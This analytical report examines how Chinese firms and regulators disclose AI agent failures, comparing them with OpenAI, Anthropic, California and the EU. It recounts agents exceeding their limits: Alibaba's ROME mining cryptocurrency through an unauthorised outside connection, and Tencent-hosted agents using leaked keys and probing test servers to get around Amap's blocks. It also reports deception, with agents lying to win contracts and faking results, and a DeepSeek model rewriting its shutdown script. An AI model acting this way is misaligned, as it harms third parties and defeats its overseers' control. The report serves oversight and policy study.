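Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, gave the most specific warning at a press conference on 1 September 2026. She said that several technology giants had recently lost control of large models, and that during safety tests agents had got around sandboxes and attacked real systems outside. She called for high vigilance about "extreme loss of control", according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

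Wang did not name the companies, but her description closely matches OpenAI's escape in July, which was famous by then. It also closely matches the invented example of the Shanghai lab, except that the real agents broke into other people's systems. The regulator therefore knows about this type of failure, but its reporting measures would probably not cover a harmless case.

In the same briefing, Wang accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports on AI models to smear their rivals' technology. She did not identify the reports, and she had apparently accepted accounts of failures at other technology giants without the same suspicion. Her remark makes officials more likely to question the motives of a foreign laboratory that finds a fault in a Chinese model.

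Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay later that month describing six main AI risks. One was a threat to the security of China's political system, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Chen also warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A security ministry might see a failure at a Chinese lab as embarrassing as well as dangerous, which would give it a reason to demand a quick report and then keep it confidential.

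The incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September could give a foreign government an early warning. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the White House described it as a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. A brief escape by an ordinary agent may not qualify.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company will compare each new model with those already available:

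- If a model is weaker than the best open-weight models, DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety assessment.
- If it matches or exceeds them, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of its weights.
- If it matches the world's leading models, DeepSeek can release the weights only when an assessment finds a sufficient safety margin. Staff must also keep a written internal record.

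Under its new AI risk management policy, DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to let people download it. This makes sense because the company's filters don't come with the download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to release openly must be tested without the filters in all four of the policy's risk areas. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

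Neither Yicai article mentions a promise to disclose incidents. The articles are short and may have left one out, but what they describe is mostly about whether to release a model. An agent can escape during testing, months before that decision. The ethics committee is internal, with members from several groups including management, the legal department and the product teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary, but no outsider is guaranteed a seat.

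The policy is still more than DeepSeek had offered before. According to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the company had reportedly evaluated frontier risks internally without publishing the results. They suggest that Beijing's cautious approach leads companies to keep such information confidential. If so, DeepSeek may be reluctant to announce an incident even if its managers would like to.

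### Duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are confidential, but the public gets safety frameworks from the largest developers, reports on new models and, from 2027, anonymised yearly summaries of incidents. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay, and a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds detail. China's four-hour limit is far stricter, but California and the EU, like China, generally don't require companies to announce each incident to the public. A developer would not necessarily have to report the Shanghai agent to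 California, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. China differs more from California and the EU in what companies must publish before anything goes wrong. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53 would make Beijing's calls for cooperation more credible. Some Chinese companies may already have such duties abroad, since the AI Act also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU.

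## AI failures at Chinese companies that became public in 2025 and 2026

The public learned of the two best-documented AI failures at Chinese companies from a technical paper and an outside investigation. As far as is publicly known, no regulator announced either. At Alibaba, security software caught an agent mining cryptocurrency during its training, and the researchers who trained it described the episode at the end of 2025. In October 2026, an international group of researchers found agents on Tencent's cloud trying to get around a map service's defences, and Tencent confirmed part of their account within two weeks.

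| Incident | When it happened | First to notice | First public account | Delay from detection to that account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME agent, Alibaba | Some time before 31 December 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The team's technical paper, 31 December 2025 | Unknown, probably under eight months |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | 28 September to 8 October 2026 | Outside researchers, 3 October | Their preliminary report, 4 October | 1 day (Tencent spoke after 13 days) |
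| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May and June 2026 | The site's administrators or OpenAI | Press reports, early September | Roughly 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Not known | September | Not known |

### The firewall alarm at Alibaba

ROME is a model that writes software and carries out other tasks on a computer. An Alibaba-affiliated team trained it partly by letting it attempt tasks in a sandbox and rewarding success. *Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, and that the team held an urgent meeting.

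The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker, much as the Beijing doctors first treated the nurse for an ordinary lung infection. But the alarms recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alarms with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code. The agent had probed Alibaba's internal network, opened a connection to a computer outside the company and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

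The team's charts of training progress showed no sign of the behaviour. The firewall alerted the team to it, much as routine sewage testing revealed the polio leak in Bilthoven. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* is slightly wrong to report that the behaviour did not appear in the training stage. It occurred during training but did not show up in the training charts.

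The researchers revised the paper in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, but the full passage was already in the first version, which they uploaded on 31 December 2025. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) came out on 7 March, 66 days after the upload. The passage starts on page 15 of a long paper about training software, under a heading about safety data, which probably explains why reporters took so long to find it. Neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately responded to Axios.

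The researchers do not say when the alarm occurred, so it is unknown how long they waited before publishing. They built ROME on Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in late April 2025, so the delay was probably less than eight months and may have been only a few weeks. They also do not say how often the agent misbehaved, how much cryptocurrency it mined or whose computer it connected to. They write that they analysed the logs of the whole dataset statistically, but they report only categories of risk, without totals.

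The team was frank in other respects. It acknowledged that the mining had raised its costs and exposed it to legal trouble, and it called current models "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". The episode was awkward because the team was promoting its sandbox software in the same paper for its strong isolation, but it also helped explain why the team had created training examples that teach an agent to avoid such behaviour. By the time outsiders read about the problem, the team had tightened its restrictions, released the model and used it in a commercial product.

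### The agents on Tencent's cloud

Swarmchasers, a group of AI safety researchers from several countries, found the second case during a hackathon. On 3 October 2026 its members began looking through the public records of a web-security service. They saw that Amap, Alibaba's map service, had suddenly become the site that the security service's users tried to reach most often. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* that the earliest request they could trace was made on the evening of 28 September UTC, early on 29 September in Beijing.

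The agents were trying to answer harmless questions, such as which entrance of Chengdu Zoo most Amap users navigate to. A person could find the answer by opening the right page, but Amap blocks automated visitors. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents then looked for ways around the block. They sent requests through other websites, tried access keys leaked in public software code, and probed Alibaba test servers not meant for the public.

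Published counts of the attempts differ because they cover different periods. Swarmchasers had recorded 2,599 attempts by 5 October, which produced at least 35,300 separate requests to Amap. *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a total of 2,818 for the whole period to 8 October. Most attempts failed. In a sample of 2,372 attempts, 45% ended at an empty page or a login screen and another 24% at a blank page. A few succeeded, and the researchers could see that 71% of the zoo's visitors were heading for the north gate.

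The group found no evidence that the agents had defeated Amap's main protections or entered its internal systems. It also did not find that they had broken out of Tencent's sandbox, according to 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), although the article's headline calls the incident a "jailbreak". The agents had some internet access from the start and used it in ways that Tencent says it did not intend. Their most serious act was probably using the leaked keys, because one set belonging to another company returned real location data.

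Two kinds of evidence linked the agents to Tencent. The agents collected results in temporary online inboxes, and Tencent cloud servers in Hong Kong had created all 17 inboxes that Swarmchasers could check. Some requests also had a label matching the name of a Tencent sandbox service. Neither would prove much alone, since anyone can rent a Tencent server, but the company later confirmed the connection.

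Swarmchasers also questioned the agents while they were still running. The group published its preliminary report on 4 October and soon saw signs that some agents had read it. It then placed a message on its website that only AI agents would notice, offering to look up map data for them. Several accepted. One told the researchers that it was working in a restricted Tencent sandbox, but declined to give further details of the system, citing security reasons. Others identified themselves as Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, but Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken.

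The agents' answers are weak evidence, because models often make false statements about themselves and the researchers were deceiving them about who was offering help. The inbox records are better evidence. Swarmchasers was also lucky that the agents sent their requests through a service that publishes its records. The group would have found nothing if they had used a private one.

### What Tencent said, and where

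Swarmchasers sent Tencent questions before publishing its full report on 14 October. Tencent did not formally answer in time, but a person close to the company told the group that the agents were part of a temporary project, since finished, to test how well other developers' models browse the web and answer questions. The project's team was separate from the one that develops Tencent's Hunyuan models.

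Chinese media reported the story the next day, before Tencent had commented. An insider told the newspaper National Business Daily that the agents had looked for every possible way to finish their tasks, had done nothing beyond normal behaviour and had not tried to hack anything (岳, 2026, *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*). This account is generous, because the agents used another company's leaked keys.

Tencent took the matter more seriously in its official statement on 16 October, which it posted on X through the account of its Hunyuan unit. It acknowledged that some agents had shown unintended browsing behaviour while it was evaluating third-party models. It said it was strengthening its network controls and its monitoring of agents, and thanked the research community.

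In its statement, Tencent said that the activity did not come from Hunyuan models and that its review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or of coordination between agents. Swarmchasers had already concluded that the agents were not coordinating in real time, so only the denial about Hunyuan models added much. That denial does not necessarily cover the computers the models ran on, which Eicher and colleagues describe as consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. Tencent did not name the models it had been testing, say how many agents were involved, or say whether it had noticed the behaviour before outsiders did.

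X is blocked in mainland China, so most people there could learn of the statement only from the media. The Chinese reports differ in their wording, which suggests that each outlet made its own translation, and none of them mentions a statement by Tencent on a domestic platform. Some of the differences changed the meaning:

- 凤凰网's *腾讯云声明：AI智能体越狱事件属意外* (2026), published that afternoon, attributed the statement to Tencent Cloud and reported that the whole incident was an accident. Tencent had called only the browsing behaviour unintended.
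- The newspaper Beijing News wrote that the activity came from evaluating third-party models and "not Tencent Cloud". Anyone who relied on this version would have thought that Tencent was denying the link to its servers.
- TechWeb's *腾讯回应AI智能体高频提取高德数据* (2026), three days after the statement, got both points right and explained that it had appeared on Hunyuan's overseas account.

A short statement in Chinese from Tencent would have prevented this confusion. The company answered its foreign critics publicly on X but left its domestic audience to rely on reporters. It may have chosen X because Swarmchasers' report had spread there. Ethan Elasky, one of the group's leaders, had posted about the report and drawn 850,000 views by 15 October.

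Alibaba, whose map service was the target, declined to comment to Reuters. None of the Chinese or foreign reports mentions a response from a regulator. The CAC may have privately asked Tencent for an explanation, but the company probably didn't have to file an incident report, since the agents apparently did no damage.

The authorities also do not seem to have stopped the Chinese press from covering the story. Several outlets named Tencent in their headlines, whereas in 2003 Guangdong banned reporting on SARS. The outlets had little reason to hold back, because the incident was minor and made American companies look worse by comparison. The article on 钛媒体 jokes about the agents' good manners and calls them gentle compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its author also suspects that Tencent was really trying to test the sandbox rather than the models, but offers no direct evidence.

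### What Reuters found and could not find

Just before the Tencent story broke, Reuters looked for similar cases and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed worrying behaviour, such as deceiving people, copying themselves or testing the limits of their permissions. Its reporters also interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry for the review, which AsiaOne carried on 30 September.

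In a March 2026 experiment, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for a simulated business contract. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities in order to win it, and kept deceiving when told to try again. In another test, agents that had failed at a task made up results and files to hide the failure.

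Most of the 20 studies were controlled experiments, and many of the researchers were trying to provoke this kind of behaviour. Such studies can show what a model does under pressure, but they don't measure how often a company's agents do it at work. Developers outside China built some of the agents using Chinese models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the examples were not especially dangerous at current levels of ability, but that misbehaviour would become harder to deal with as agents improved.

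Reuters found no escape to the wider internet and no agent that had evaded shutdown. The closest case is ROME, which opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its developers do not report that the model copied itself or kept running against their wishes, so whether this counts as an escape depends on the definition.

The timing supports Scott Singer's warning to Reuters that Chinese incidents might go unreported. When the review appeared, the agents on Tencent's cloud had been sending requests to Amap for about a day. The reporters could not have known this, and Tencent may not have known either. The review also relied on what researchers and companies had written down. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did not respond to the reporters' questions, and neither did the CAC or the foreign ministry.

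The Straits Times, carrying a later Reuters report, described Tencent's statement as apparently the first acknowledgement of rogue agents by a major Chinese company. That is correct if the paper on ROME does not count. The paper came from researchers working with Alibaba and named Alibaba Cloud, but the company made no statement of its own.

### OpenAI's longer list

Tencent acknowledged its one incident on 16 October. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had by the same date published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The two companies did not face equal scrutiny, so these counts do not show whose agents behave worse.

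OpenAI was sometimes slow to disclose failures, and was not always the first to do so. Two outside researchers found its agents' messages on the German wiki in late August, about two months after the activity ended. Australia waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach. Its prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. Tencent issued its statement 12 days after the first outside report, which looks fast compared with either case, though it had far less to admit.

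The companies differed more clearly in how much they published afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring software detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face the next day. It published a detailed technical report 37 days later. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. In October it described milder behaviour, such as agents getting round the limits of their tools and obtaining data that they should have paid for. The October report is the fairest comparison with Tencent, because the agents behaved in much the same way. Anthropic explained what its agents had done, whereas Tencent wrote only a few sentences and the details came from Swarmchasers.

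American companies had been under pressure all summer, so they may have been open as much because of outside scrutiny as because of policy. Chinese officials added to that pressure. In its 17 September post about the German wiki, the Ministry of State Security complained that the companies involved had reportedly spotted the abnormal activity within weeks but had not promptly given details or a specific warning. Similar activity then appeared on another foreign platform, according to Global Times. The ministry advised anyone whose agent oversteps its limits to stop the agent immediately and keep the records.

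This was good advice, and it also applied to Tencent a month later, though the ministry is not known to have commented on that case. The agents on Tencent's cloud kept running for four days after Swarmchasers' preliminary report, and nobody outside the company knows whether it has kept the records.

### The four predictions so far

Both Chinese cases were public before the predictions were written in December 2026, so a good fit is weaker evidence than if the predictions had come first. The cases can still show where a prediction is wrong or too vague.

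The ROME paper almost exactly matches the first statement predicted for failures noticed inside a lab. It gives no dates and describes the problem as already fixed. The predicted delay of 3 to 12 months is untested because nobody outside the team knows when the alarm went off. If it went off in November 2025, disclosure came sooner than predicted. Readers also can't tell from one paper how many similar failures stayed secret.

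No known case properly tests the prediction for failures that another Chinese organisation notices first. Alibaba might have provided one, because Amap's defences blocked most of the agents' attempts. Its engineers may have mistaken the attempts for ordinary automated traffic, which a popular map service must see all the time. If they recognised a rival's AI agents, they kept quiet about it, as the prediction would suggest. But Swarmchasers published within six days of the first request, which left little time to see what Alibaba would have done.

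Tencent's response matched every part of the prediction for failures noticed abroad. The company replied within two weeks of foreign publication, 12 days after the preliminary report and two days after the full one. It confirmed a narrow technical point, promised a fix and is not known to have released any logs. Officials did not comment. But this was an easy case for Tencent, which could truthfully blame other developers' models for a few thousand mostly failed attempts to look up zoo entrances. A break-in at a foreign bank by one of Tencent's own models would be a much harder test, as would a foreign report that Tencent believed to be false. Moonshot's sandbox failure in August is a poorer guide because it happened in someone else's test.

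The prediction for failures that harm many people in China is untested, since no such failure is publicly known. It rests on the reasoning that officials and companies speak soonest while harm is still spreading, and the Tencent case raises a small doubt about this. Tencent said nothing while the agents were active. It made its statement eight days after they had stopped, when a widely read report had made silence embarrassing, so publicity seems to have mattered more than the continuing activity. The doubt is small because hardly anyone needed a warning, apart from the company whose leaked keys the agents were using. Tencent was therefore under much less pressure to speak than Beijing's health officials, who had hundreds of people to quarantine.
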